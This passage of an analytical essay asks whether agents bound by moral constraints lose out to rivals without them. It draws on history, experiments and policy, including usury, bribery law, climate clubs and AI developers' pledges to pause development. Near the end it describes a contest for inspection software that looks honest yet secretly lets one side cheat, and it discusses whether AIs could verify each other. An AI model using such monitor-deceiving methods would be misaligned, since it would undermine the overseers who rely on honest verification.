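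The owner could also use software that isn't conscious, which would need no protections. If it did the same work for 1 an hour, his scruples would put him at no disadvantage. Bostrom notes that robots without feelings might increase the resources available to conscious beings. In his scenario, they become a threat only when they compete with conscious beings for the same resources.

Nobody knows whether tools can be that capable without being conscious. Brian Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, thinks consciousness may be useful for planning and self-understanding, though he allows that he may lack the imagination to picture intelligence without it. He worries that advanced AI systems might contain huge numbers of small programs that suffer, and that their owners would care more about profit than about the suffering. Bales doubts that anyone could be confident that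 very sophisticated AI lacked moral status, because nobody understands well enough what gives a being that status. A strict owner might therefore have to avoid many harmless tools.

### When does coercion pay?

Russian serfdom offers some evidence about whether a ban on forced labour puts owners at a disadvantage. Russian peasants were free before 1550 but were serfs a century later. Evsey Domar's *The Causes of Slavery* (1969) attributes the change to plentiful land and scarce workers. Landowners who competed for workers had to pay them nearly everything they produced, so landowners could live off their estates only once the state had stopped the peasants from moving.

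In Domar's model, an owner can profit more from slaves even when free workers produce more. Suppose a slave produces 7 and costs 3 to keep, while a free worker produces 10 and earns 8. The owner gets 4 from the slave and 2 from the free worker, so he keeps the slave. But if population growth pushes the free wage down to 3.2, a free worker costs only 0.2 more than a slave. The owner then has no economic reason to keep slaves if free workers produce over 0.2 more.

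Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, argue that labor scarcity can also protect workers if it gives them better alternatives. In their model, an employer can spend money on "guns", meaning anything that makes it harder to refuse a job, such as guards, confiscated papers or friendly courts. Coercion makes workers try harder, but they lose more than the employer gains. The employer doesn't bear their losses, so a coercive firm can outcompete others even though it does more harm than good overall.

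Employers coerce workers less when they have better alternatives. A digital worker might have none, since it can't run unless somebody lets it use a computer. If the model applies, employers would coerce digital workers heavily unless those workers could earn money and rent computers themselves.

Free minds might also produce more because, in the model, coerced workers avoid learning skills that would make them more valuable to their current employer, who would then coerce them harder. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that this is why forced labour is common in heavy, unskilled work and rare in jobs that need specialised skill or care. An owner of copies could partly avoid this problem by training one willing copy and then copying it. The model also assumes that workers dislike effort, so we can learn little from it about willing servants, which would have no reason to hold back.

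These arguments suggest that the cost of treating digital minds morally would change as copies multiplied. The first copies of a skilled engineer might earn 50 an hour and cost 1 to run. Granting them rest, retirement and protection from deletion would reduce their owner's profit only from 49 to 48.75, while freeing them and letting them keep their wages would reduce it to zero. The forum post *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* compares humans who free their AIs to the aristocrats of the industrial revolution, many of whom prospered even as their class lost its dominance, because most of the new wealth did not come at their expense. Humans could likewise get richer while their share of the world's wealth fell. Once wages fell to 1 an hour, an owner would lose no profit by freeing his copies, but the copies could not afford to rest because their wages would only just cover their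 running costs.

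## Can a scrupulous agent leave the forbidden work to others?

An owner who won't overwork digital minds could still buy what other people's overworked minds produce. More generally, an agent that refuses to do something itself can often pay someone who has no objection to do it. Its scruple no longer slows it down if this gives it everything the forbidden act would have, which depends mostly on the price.

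### Who gets the gains from trade

Suppose two agents each hold 100. One has no scruples and grows by 10 a year. The other refuses to use a forbidden method and grows by 6. The scrupulous agent then starts buying the product of that method from its rival. The product is worth 4 more to the buyer than it takes to make, and the price determines how the two agents split that surplus.

| Buyer's part of the surplus | Scrupulous agent grows by | Rival grows by | Gap |
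|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 14 | 8 |
| A quarter | 7 | 13 | 6 |
| Half | 8 | 12 | 4 |
| Three quarters | 9 | 11 | 2 |
| All | 10 | 10 | 0 |

If the two split the surplus equally, both grow faster than before, but the gap is still 4. The gap narrows only if the scrupulous agent gets more than half. If the rival is the only supplier, it can hold out for most of the surplus, and the scrupulous agent may then lose share faster than if it had never traded. If many suppliers compete, they undercut each other until the price barely covers their costs. The scrupulous agent then keeps the whole surplus and grows by 10, the same as the suppliers.

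The threshold of one half holds only for agents of equal size. The same gain adds more to the growth rate of a small agent than a large one, so the gap between growth rates narrows only if the buyer's share of the surplus exceeds its share of their combined holdings. Suppose scrupulous agents hold 10 and the others hold 90, and the surplus is again 4 percent of what the buyers hold. An equal split raises the scrupulous agents' growth rate from 6 to 8 percent and their suppliers' from 10 to about 10.2 percent. If the scrupulous agents hold 90 and the others 10, an equal split still raises the buyers' growth rate to 8 percent, but it raises the suppliers' to 28 percent. A scrupulous minority can therefore close much of the gap through trade, while a scrupulous majority risks making a few unscrupulous suppliers rich.

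The honest merchant on the river could use this method without lying, by selling his damp cargo, truthfully described, to a dealer who will pass it off as sound. A buyer downriver would still pay full price for damp grain. The cargo is worth 86 as feed and 106 to the dealer, so at a price of 96 the merchant and the dealer each gain 10. Since one cargo in ten is damp, the merchant's average profit rises from 4 to 5. If dealers compete for damp grain, the price approaches 106 and his average profit approaches 6, which is what a liar earns.

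Forbidden acts are harder to buy when they consist of taking something, because whoever does the taking can keep the prize. An agent that won't seize an unclaimed asteroid can buy it from the agent that did, but a sole owner will ask for close to its full value. Buyers also come to depend on their suppliers. A state that relies on a ruthless ally to strike first for it may keep pace with its rivals for decades and then find that the ally has changed sides.

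### Lending at interest in medieval Europe

For centuries the Catholic Church forbade lending money at interest, although trade depended on credit. It counted any return above the sum lent as usury. Koyama (2010), in *Evading the 'Taint of Usury'*, examines why the ban lasted and how it affected credit markets. An earlier version of his paper quotes theologians who treated the ban much like a side constraint. William of Auxerre, who died in 1231, granted that usury might benefit the community but still condemned it as theft. Cardinal Robert of Courson held that even lending in the hope of gain was a sin. A lender found guilty by a court had to return the interest, lost his good name and might also be fined.

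Christians could borrow from people whom the rule did not bind in the same way. Jewish law allowed Jews to lend at interest to non-Jews, and many rulers let them do so. Rulers also sold licences to Christian pawnbrokers, often from northern Italy. The lenders kept little of the surplus because the rulers could take it. English kings taxed Jewish lenders at will, and when Aaron of Lincoln, one of the richest, died in 1186, the king seized his estate. Edward I banned Jews from lending at interest in 1275 and expelled them from England in 1290. Lending thus made some families rich for a time but left them exposed to the rulers who had allowed it.

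Christian merchants also disguised interest. With a bill of exchange, a lender in Florence could hand over florins and receive pounds in London months later, at a rate that usually left him a profit. Theologians objected to usury partly because its gain was certain, whereas the gain on a bill depended on exchange rates. Some merchants used the same paperwork for loans that had nothing to do with moving money abroad. Cardinal Cajetan accepted genuine exchange but condemned this "dry exchange" as hidden usury.

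Theologians also loosened the usury ban themselves. In the thirteenth century, Aquinas let a lender claim compensation for a loss that the loan caused him, but not for profit he might have made with the money (*Summa Theologica*). Later theologians allowed compensation for lost profit too. In the twentieth century, Cardinal van Roey argued that modern capitalism entitles almost anyone with the right intentions to claim it, which leaves little for the ban to forbid. The change was slow, and Munro (2011) calls it a myth that people stopped observing the doctrine in Reformation Europe.

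Many historians have concluded that a ban merchants could evade can't have held the economy back much. Koyama replies that evasion used up resources. Courts would not enforce a loan at interest, so a borrower could refuse to pay. The disguised contracts were also harder to write and supervise, and many smaller merchants, unlike large ones, couldn't manage them. Capital therefore moved away from domestic industry and towards international trade, where interest was easier to hide. In the trade example, if evasion used up 1 of the surplus of 4, even a buyer with many competing suppliers would grow by 9 and still fall behind.

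The ban also reduced the number of lenders. Koyama suggests that it lasted partly because it kept competitors out, which let rulers, the Church and a few merchant-bankers earn monopoly profits. The Church received its share through donations and the interest that repentant lenders gave up. A pious merchant therefore paid more when he borrowed, besides earning no interest on his savings.

Koyama's argument rests on a theoretical model and historical examples, and he doesn't measure how much growth the ban prevented. Interest on commercial loans in the Italian cities fell from 20–25 percent in the twelfth and early thirteenth centuries to 7–15 percent between 1250 and 1350, while the Church was enforcing the ban more strictly. It might have fallen further without the ban.

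### Who gets the blame

An agent that leaves the forbidden work to others may still lose its good reputation if people hold it responsible for what its suppliers do. Several laboratory experiments suggest that people mostly don't.

Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010), in *Self-Interest through Delegation*, had participants repeatedly decide how much money to share with a recipient, or hire agents to decide for them. Across several versions of the experiment, recipients got significantly less when agents made the decision, and in many cases close to nothing. The usual explanation is that the person hiring the agent feels less responsible, and the agent feels he is only following orders. However, people who choose to decide for themselves may be unusually selfish. Ezquerra Guerra and Kujal (2020), in *Self-selecting into being a dictator*, let participants choose whether to delegate, and those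 who decided for themselves gave less than the agents did.

*Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)* (Coffman 2011) measured how bystanders react. A player could keep $10 instead of sharing it with a poorer player, or take the money from an intermediary who would otherwise have had to share it. A fourth player saw everything and could punish the first. Taking all $10 through the intermediary left the poorer player with nothing, just as keeping it directly did, but it drew less punishment, even when the intermediary was completely passive. Participants played all four roles during the session, so those who punished also knew what the other roles were like.

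Coffman's bystanders could punish only the first player. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, let the people who lost money decide whom to punish. Students in Zurich played in groups of four. Player A could give everyone 5 points, or give himself and player B 9 each and the other two players 1 each. He could also make B choose instead. Afterwards one of the other two, picked at random, could give up 1 point to take up to 7 points from the rest of the group. The table shows the average number of points that A and B lost when the unfair split went ahead. The last two rows are for versions where A could delegate only to a die, or could not choose the unfair split himself.

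| How the unfair split came about | Points taken from A | Points taken from B |
|---|---|---|
| A chose it | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| A delegated and B chose it | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| A delegated to a die, which landed on it | 2.98 | 0.68 |
| A was unable to choose it, but delegated and B chose it | 1.53 | 2.85 |

Players who delegated earned an average of 5.93 points, more than those who chose the fair split (4.80) or the unfair one (4.73). Only 17 percent of A players delegated when nobody could punish, but 56 percent did when they risked punishment. The option to delegate barely changed what happened to the victims. The fair split went ahead in 61 percent of groups, compared with 63 percent when A had to choose himself.

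The last row is closest to the position of an agent with a scruple, because A could not choose the unfair split himself and could only leave the choice to B, who might. The victims still blamed B more than A. These A players averaged 6.42 points when they delegated and 4.89 when they chose the fair split. But the rules of the game prevented them from choosing the unfair split, and people might judge an agent more harshly if its own principles ruled out the act and it then paid someone else to do it. The sums were also small, about $2.40 a point. In another version, participants played ten rounds with changing partners. Delegation rose from 53 percent in the first five rounds to 66 percent in the last five, but victims punished in the same way throughout and did not learn to shift the blame from the person who made the choice to the one who delegated it.

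### Has the agent kept its rule?

An agent can escape blame and still have broken its own rule. Aquinas discussed the borrower's side of this problem in the article *Whether it is lawful to borrow money under a condition of usury*. He thought it wrong to induce anyone to sin, but permissible to use a sin that someone else is ready to commit. A person in need may therefore borrow from a professional usurer, just as a man caught by thieves may tell them where his property is to save his life.

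Aquinas added conditions that a competitor would find hard to meet. The borrower must have a good end, such as relieving his own or another's need, and it isn't clear that keeping up with a richer rival is one. Aquinas also held that someone who deposits money with a usurer only to keep it safe does nothing wrong if the usurer has plenty of other money to lend, but shares the usurer's guilt if the usurer could not lend without the deposit. So it mattered to Aquinas whether the wrong would have happened anyway.

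Bernard Williams gave the best-known modern case in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George is a chemist who can't find work, and his family is suffering as a result. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the colleague answers that if he refuses, the job will go to a man with no such scruples, who will pursue the research with more zeal. A utilitarian would apparently have to tell George to accept.

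Suppose George would advance the research by 4 units a year and the other man by 6. If the other man is certain to get the job, George's refusal speeds up the work by 2 units a year. If the other man has only a chance *p* of getting it, and the job otherwise stays empty, refusing leads to an average of 6*p* units a year, which is less than 4 when *p* is below two thirds. So the claim that someone else will do it anyway has to be fairly likely to be true before it counts in favour of accepting. The people who make this claim often want the job filled.

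Williams's objection would stand even if the colleague were right. He held that each person is specially responsible for what he himself does, and that a theory attacks George's integrity if it requires him to set aside his deepest convictions because of another man's plans. Nozick's side constraints similarly forbid George's own act regardless of what the other man does. If George refuses, he loses the salary and his rival gains it.

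The excuse is also weaker for a buyer than for George. George would fill a job that exists whether or not he takes it, while a buyer adds an order. If the scrupulous agent buys ten units of a forbidden product, the price rises slightly and some other buyers drop out. If those buyers give up four units, suppliers make six more than they otherwise would have. Sellers in the mouse experiment, who could tell themselves that somebody else would make the deal, were closer to George's position.

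Philosophers disagree about whether people must make a difference to a wrong to be responsible for it. Christopher Kutz argues in *Complicity* (2000) that people are accountable for a wrong they intentionally take part in, however little their part changed the outcome. One of his examples is the Allied bombing of Dresden, where no single crew made much difference to the fire. On this view, George would share responsibility for the weapons if he took the job. A buyer who commissions forbidden work would seem to share responsibility too, but one who buys a finished product off the shelf may not.

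Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin argue in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) that the degree of complicity depends on how bad the main wrong is, how freely and knowingly the contributor acted, how much the contribution mattered, and how far the contributor shared the wrongdoer's purpose. They also think a complicit act can be right on balance. In 1994, aid workers fed Rwandan refugees in camps that the perpetrators of the genocide largely controlled, and some stayed because the refugees would otherwise have starved. The honest merchant who sells damp grain to a cheat does badly on most of these criteria. He knows what the dealer will do, nobody forces him to sell, and the higher price he gets comes entirely from the fraud.

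How much an agent can gain by outsourcing thus depends on what its rule forbids. In the example of the agents that grow by 6 and 10, the scrupulous agent can grow by as much as 10 if its rule forbids only doing the work itself and suppliers compete. If the rule also forbids commissioning the work, the agent has to wait for finished goods to reach the market, and may get fewer of them at a higher price. If the rule forbids profiting from the work, the agent grows by only 6. A narrower rule slows the agent down less, but it also does less for the people it was meant to protect.

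### Paying others to stop

Buying the forbidden product pays a rival to do more of what the agent objects to, but an agent can also pay a rival to do less of it. Ord's *Moral Trade* (2015) describes trade that is possible because people have different moral views. In his example, Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about animals, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty but eats meat. Paul agrees to become a vegetarian if Victoria gives 1 percent of her income to the poor. Each makes a small sacrifice, and each thinks the world is better for it. Victoria could also pay strangers to stop eating meat.

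Paying a rival to stop is ruinous for a competitor, as it would be for the honest merchant who paid the liar. If one agent grows by 6 and the other by 10, compensating the second in money for giving up its method would double the gap from 4 to 8. In a deal like Victoria's and Paul's, neither party gives the other resources it can use to expand. Suppose the unscrupulous agent gives up its method, which lowers its growth to 6, and in return the scrupulous agent gives up something its rival finds wrong, which lowers the scrupulous agent's growth to 5. The gap falls to 1. This works only if the rival has moral concerns of its own. Paul has them, but Carlsmith's locusts would want only more growth.

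Ord points out that side constraints allow many such trades, as long as the agent does not have to break its own rule. The constraints may even permit outsourcing, since someone who thinks she must not lie, even to prevent suffering, might think it acceptable to persuade someone else to lie. He also expects strict honesty to help an agent make deals, just as partners prefer a merchant who never commits fraud.

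Trust is the main practical obstacle to these trades. Victoria has to know that Paul isn't secretly eating meat, and Ord suggests receipts, annual checks, or deposits that a cheater forfeits. She also has to know that Paul would not have given up meat anyway, which is harder because no contract can settle it. Such trades are therefore rare, though voters in different American states swapped votes through websites in 2000 and 2004. In 2012 the site Repledge planned to match donations to the two main parties and send the money to charity instead, but it shut down before making any trades.

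Rivals have more reason than friends to exploit these problems. Ord warns that someone might start eating meat hoping others will pay him to stop. A rival that grows by 6 and has never used the forbidden method could likewise threaten to adopt it unless it is paid up to 4 a year. Ord doubts this would do lasting harm, since people would stop making offers they thought made things worse. A scrupulous agent could also offer to pay only those already using the method, but then its money would go to the competitors who had already gained the most from the method.

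## Can a coalition make every competitor bear the same constraint?

An agent that can't or won't leave the forbidden work to others may try to stop everyone from doing it. If every competitor keeps the same rule, nobody gains share by breaking it, and the handicap drops out of the replicator equation. A coalition can push outsiders towards the rule by refusing to trade with anyone who breaks it.

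### How large the coalition has to be

Suppose breaking a rule adds 4 percentage points to a country's yearly growth, and losing all its foreign trade would subtract 10. A coalition with a fraction *x* of the world economy can withhold only that fraction of the trade, so excluding a rule-breaker lowers its growth by 10*x* points. The rule-breaker would still come out 1 point ahead if the coalition had 30 percent of the world economy, but 1 point behind if it had 50 percent. Once the coalition's share passes 40 percent, breaking the rule reduces a country's growth.

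If exclusion costs the members nothing, their handicap is

*h* = 4 − 10*x*.

When the coalition's share is below 40 percent, the handicap is positive, so the coalition loses share. That weakens its threat, which makes the handicap larger. Above 40 percent, the coalition gains share and its threat grows.

This makes it hard to start a coalition. Suppose there are ten countries of equal size. The first to adopt the rule gives up 4 points of growth and can threaten the others with a loss of only 1. When three have adopted it, outsiders still do better by staying out, and members would do better by leaving. When five have adopted it, the other five want to join. All ten might prefer that everyone keep the rule, but none wants to adopt it first.

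Countries can avoid the disadvantage of committing first by making promises that take effect only when enough others have made them. If each country signs on condition that the signatories together hold more than half of the world economy, it can sign early without being bound before the other signatories are.

But exclusion usually hurts both sides. If members lose as much from each broken trade link as outsiders do, a country that joins gives up 10(1 − *x*) in trade with outsiders, while staying out changes its growth by 4 − 10*x*. Joining is then better only when *x* is above 70 percent. A coalition therefore needs a penalty that does little harm to its own members.

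### Tariffs on outsiders

William Nordhaus designed such a penalty for climate policy. A country that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost, but most of the benefit goes to other countries. In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) calculates that if ten identical countries each acted only in their own interest, they would price carbon at a tenth of the best level, because each would count only its own tenth of the damage. Treaties without penalties barely help. In his simple model with identical countries, the only stable coalitions have two or three members, since a country in a larger one does better by leaving and letting the others cut emissions.

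Nordhaus's proposed club sets a minimum carbon price for its members and puts a small, uniform tariff on everything they import from non-members. Many economists prefer to tax imports according to the carbon emitted in making them, which would miss most emissions. American coal-fired power stations, for example, emit a great deal, but the United States exports less than 1 percent of its electricity. In his model, a small tariff on all imports also benefits the countries that impose it, so members have an incentive to enforce it.

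He simulated 15 regions under 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff. No region joined the coalition without a tariff. In one example, the United States decides whether to join when all the other rich countries are members and the carbon price is $25 a ton. It would lose $8.2 billion a year by joining if there were no tariff, but gain $44.1 billion if members imposed a 4 percent tariff on outsiders.

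At a carbon price of $25, tariffs of 2 or 3 percent were enough to bring in every region. At $50, a 5 percent tariff achieved over nine tenths of the possible gains. At $100, most regions preferred to pay the tariff, which left the club with so few members that the tariff hardly hurt anyone. With medium tariffs, the average global carbon price was lower when the club required $100 than when it required $50. A coalition enforcing a demanding moral rule has the same problem. If breaking the rule in the first example gained 8 points instead of 4, the coalition would need to include 80 percent of the world economy, and if it gained 12, no coalition would be large enough.

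Nordhaus also started his simulation with the countries that had accepted binding limits under the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty with no penalties for staying out. Their coalition fell apart in every run. But his club works only if other countries don't retaliate, and he assumes that countries change trade law to forbid retaliation. He doesn't say how a club would get its first members, and he warns that using tariffs this way could damage the open trading system.

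The regions in the model join the coalition to avoid a tariff, whether or not they support its cause. A coalition can likewise get governments to adopt a moral rule they don't believe in, but those governments will have a strong incentive to cheat.

### The American ban on foreign bribery

In 1977 the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA) made the United States the first country to make it a crime for its companies to bribe foreign officials. Hines (1995), in *Forbidden Payment*, found that four measures of American business activity in countries where bribery was common all fell sharply after the ban. He concluded that the law had weakened American firms without making bribery much less important in foreign business. Other early studies found no significant effect. *The Political Economy of the FCPA* (2017) notes that enforcement was sparse for decades, with only 52 actions by the end of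 2000. Companies may therefore have lost less than a strict reading of the law would suggest.

Large American companies hoped Congress would repeal the ban on foreign bribes. When they gave up on that, they lobbied for other countries to adopt it, according to D'Souza's *The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention* (2009). At the time, several members of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, let companies deduct foreign bribes from their taxes. Germany, France, Japan and Britain worried that countries that ratified a ban early would lose trade. The negotiators therefore agreed in 1997 that the convention would take effect only once five of the ten largest OECD exporters, together accounting for at least 60 percent of OECD exports, had ratified it. It took effect in February 1999, and its members eventually accounted for more than three quarters of the world's exports.

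D'Souza compared exports before and after each country adopted the ban. Exports to a country about as corrupt as Croatia fell by 5.6 percent relative to exports to one about as corrupt as Italy. If markets as corrupt as Croatia took a fifth of a country's exports, and its sales elsewhere stayed the same, it would lose about 1 percent of its exports once, rather than face a lasting handicap to growth. The relative fall was 13.1 percent for standardised goods but 3.3 percent for specialised ones. This may be because an official who wants a bribe can easily find another seller of standardised goods.

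The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention does not penalise countries that stay out. In 2009, bribing foreign officials was still legal in most countries, including China, Russia and India. China outlawed it in 2011, and Russia joined the convention in 2012. Members review each other's enforcement but can do little more than criticise, and D'Souza reported that enforcement varied widely.

American prosecutors partly made up for this by charging foreign companies, often ones that listed shares in the United States or had large operations there. *Policeman for the World* (Christensen, Maffett and Rauter, 2020) counts only 53 successful prosecutions from 1977 to 2004, almost none of them against foreign firms. In the next 15 years there were over 300, more than a third of them against foreign firms. Prosecutors often didn't have to prove that a company had intended to bribe anyone, because they could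 bring a civil case over its failure to keep the records and controls that the law requires.

After this change, investment from OECD countries in highly corrupt countries fell by about 2.9 percent as a fraction of the investors' GDP. Other countries' firms cut back at least as much as American firms did, so Christensen and colleagues concluded that the wider enforcement had not put American firms at a further disadvantage and might have made competition more equal. Some countries outside the convention invested more, but not enough to make up for the decline. The corrupt countries, many of them poor, therefore received less investment overall, a loss that the members' growth figures don't include.

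In February 2025, President Trump ordered prosecutors to pause enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act for up to 180 days. The White House argued that the law stopped American companies from doing what their foreign competitors commonly did. Christensen and colleagues quote an earlier interview in which Trump called it a "horrible law". Since American prosecutors had also been pursuing foreign companies, the pause relieved some of the competitors that the White House had complained about.

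In June 2025 the Justice Department replaced the pause with narrower guidelines, telling prosecutors to concentrate on cases that involved drug cartels, threatened national security or deprived identifiable American companies of a fair chance to compete, and to leave routine business practices alone. The law remained in force throughout, since only Congress can repeal it. Prosecutors generally have five years to bring a bribery case, so a company that paid a bribe in 2025 could still face charges under the next president. Britain, France and Switzerland responded to the uncertainty in March 2025 by setting up a joint anti-corruption task force.

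The convention covered far more than the 40 percent of world trade in the threshold example, but its size didn't matter because a member that stopped enforcing the rule lost no trade with the others. The rule depended on each government's own commitment and on American prosecutors, and that commitment weakened when an American government decided the rule was a handicap.

### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 limits trade with non-members. Members may not supply them with the most dangerous chemicals. Since 2000, members also may not trade with them in a second group of chemicals, which includes thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both ink and mustard gas. Members may supply a third group, which includes phosgene, only if the buyer's government certifies that the chemicals are for peaceful use.

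These limits target only the chemicals at issue, so they resemble the carbon duties that Nordhaus thought too weak. But they hit a single industry with political influence. When the US Senate debated the treaty in 1997, American chemical companies warned that they might lose up to $600 million a year in sales if the United States stayed out. The Senate approved the treaty five days before it took effect. The country had already decided to destroy most of its chemical weapons, so it gave up much less by joining than a state that relied on them would have.

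Nearly every country has now joined the treaty, the exceptions being Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan. The trade limits put little pressure on a country like North Korea, which already trades very little with most members. Syria joined in 2013 because the United States threatened air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus. International investigators later concluded that Syrian forces had used sarin and chlorine after Syria joined, despite the treaty's inspections.

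### AI developers

The starting problem is especially acute for companies that build advanced AI, because a developer that slows down alone may be overtaken within months. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

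This condition limits how much Anthropic can lose. With a six-month lead, it could pause for nearly six months and still be ahead. But if every developer adopted the same condition, only the leader would ever pause, and only until the runner-up had nearly caught up. In a close race, nobody would pause. Developers could instead follow the model of the OECD convention and promise to pause once those with, say, 60 percent of the industry's computing power have made the same promise. That could stop most of them at once.

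In September 2026 Amodei proposed something closer to this in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Its three steps were to place outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinate the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed and promised to match that commitment, the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (September 2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry didn't need to slow down, ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026).

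A company can accept outside evaluators on its own because they are relatively cheap. Slowing down requires a coalition, but an agreement between competitors to slow down could break American antitrust law unless the government approved it.

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump. Its terms cover internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, September 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). They concern how each company supervises itself, not how fast it develops AI. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Trump said he would name someone to oversee it, and on 4 October he put Jay Clayton in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force".

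Nvidia's signature could matter most in the long run, because it supplies chips to most of the industry. If it refused to sell to developers that broke a rule, losing access to its chips would hurt them far more than losing a few customers. The reported terms don't require it to refuse. Chinese developers did not sign. In late September, the American and Chinese governments announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue, but neither limits what developers may do.

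### Assadi's three conditions

Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, asks what could stop competition from taking the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. He calls this an "evolutionary future" and gives the spread of farming as an early example. Farmers were often worse fed and sicker than hunter-gatherers, but their land supported more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Nobody at the time could have organised everyone to stay hunter-gatherers.

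Assadi thinks it is difficult to see how people could escape such pressures without at least one of these conditions:

- A world government could ban practices that bring a competitive advantage but that people don't want.
- Strong multilateral coordination could let separate states or other groups enforce such bans together.
- A strong defensive advantage could let each group ignore its rivals, because they couldn't take what it had.

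These conditions make a choice possible but don't guarantee a good one. A world government might choose badly, or it might last a million years and then break up into competing states.

Assadi uses the three conditions to put a lower limit on the probability of an evolutionary future. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80 percent chance that no world government will form, a 70 percent chance that strong coordination will then also be missing, and a 50 percent chance that defence won't have a strong advantage either. The limit is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 28 percent. If each figure were around 20 percent, the limit would be below 1 percent. He doesn't defend particular numbers, but argues that only someone very confident about at least one condition can dismiss the danger. The calculation assumes that competition always wins when all three are absent.

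In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licences and divided the fishing grounds into numbered spots. Each licensed fisher drew a spot by lot and moved along by one every day. The fishers enforced these rules themselves, without a government, which was easy because anyone who took the wrong spot would meet the person whose turn it was. States trying to limit secret weapons can't detect violations so easily.

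Assadi also discusses a proposal for countries to deposit large sums that they lose if they break a treaty. In the threshold example, a deposit worth more than the gain from cheating would prevent cheating even in a coalition of two, but it would not constrain outsiders, who have made no deposit.

The third condition helps scrupulous agents only if it is met in time. Assadi mentions the people of the Andaman Islands, whom the sea long protected from farming societies. He also raises Shulman's idea of competing hard first and living by one's values later, though a side constraint may rule out that strategy.

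### Who enforces the rule?

Enforcement may require acts that the members' own rule forbids. Britain needed warships to end much of the slave trade, and a coalition of pacifists would not have had any. Even a trade embargo, if severe, can deprive ordinary people of food or medicine, so members who refuse to harm the innocent may be unable to impose one. A rule that forbids attacking first but allows force against those who break it would avoid some of these difficulties. Christiano's exception, in which the majority suppresses anyone unscrupulous, requires the majority to have a rule of this kind.

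Refusing to trade is also a weak threat against a rival that needs little trade. If losing all its trade would cost the rule-breaker in the first example only 3 points of growth instead of 10, it would come out ahead by breaking the rule. An economy in which machines did all the work and made their own replacements might need this little trade.

The threat weakens further when the coalition can't reliably detect cheating. Suppose it catches a rule-breaker with probability *q*. The expected loss from exclusion is then 10*qx*, so the coalition needs more than 0.4/*q* of the world economy. If it catches half of all cheats, it needs more than 80 percent. If it catches fewer than four in ten, no coalition is large enough. Members that keep the rule lose the most, since they give up the 4 points while undetected cheats keep both the points and their trade.

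Assadi describes a programming contest that shows how hard monitoring can be. Contestants had to write software for inspecting nuclear warheads that looked honest to expert judges but secretly let one side cheat. The winning program could accept an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept. Some writers expect advanced AIs to solve the monitoring problem by showing each other their code. Assadi is not convinced, because an AI built like today's systems might understand its own workings little better than people understand their brains.

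A coalition strong enough to overcome all of this would itself be dangerous. Carlsmith points out that restraining ruthless competitors could mean forbidding people to create certain kinds of agents, or limiting space settlement, reproduction, technology and armies. He compares this to Cronus, who in Greek myth ate his children because a prophecy said they would overthrow him. People who ask for such controls imagine the version they want, he says, but they may get tyranny, or a stagnant order that protects those already in charge. He still thinks the best futures would probably require a good deal of control over competition.

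Assadi shares the concern about tyranny. He quotes the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that a world dictatorship could stagnate without falling behind, because there would be no other country to overtake it. A single authority would escape the competition that penalizes both scruples and bad government. Assadi suggests that coordination between states may be a more promising aim than world government. Members would be free to quit, which makes tyranny less likely but also means that any of them can abandon the rule when it becomes burdensome.
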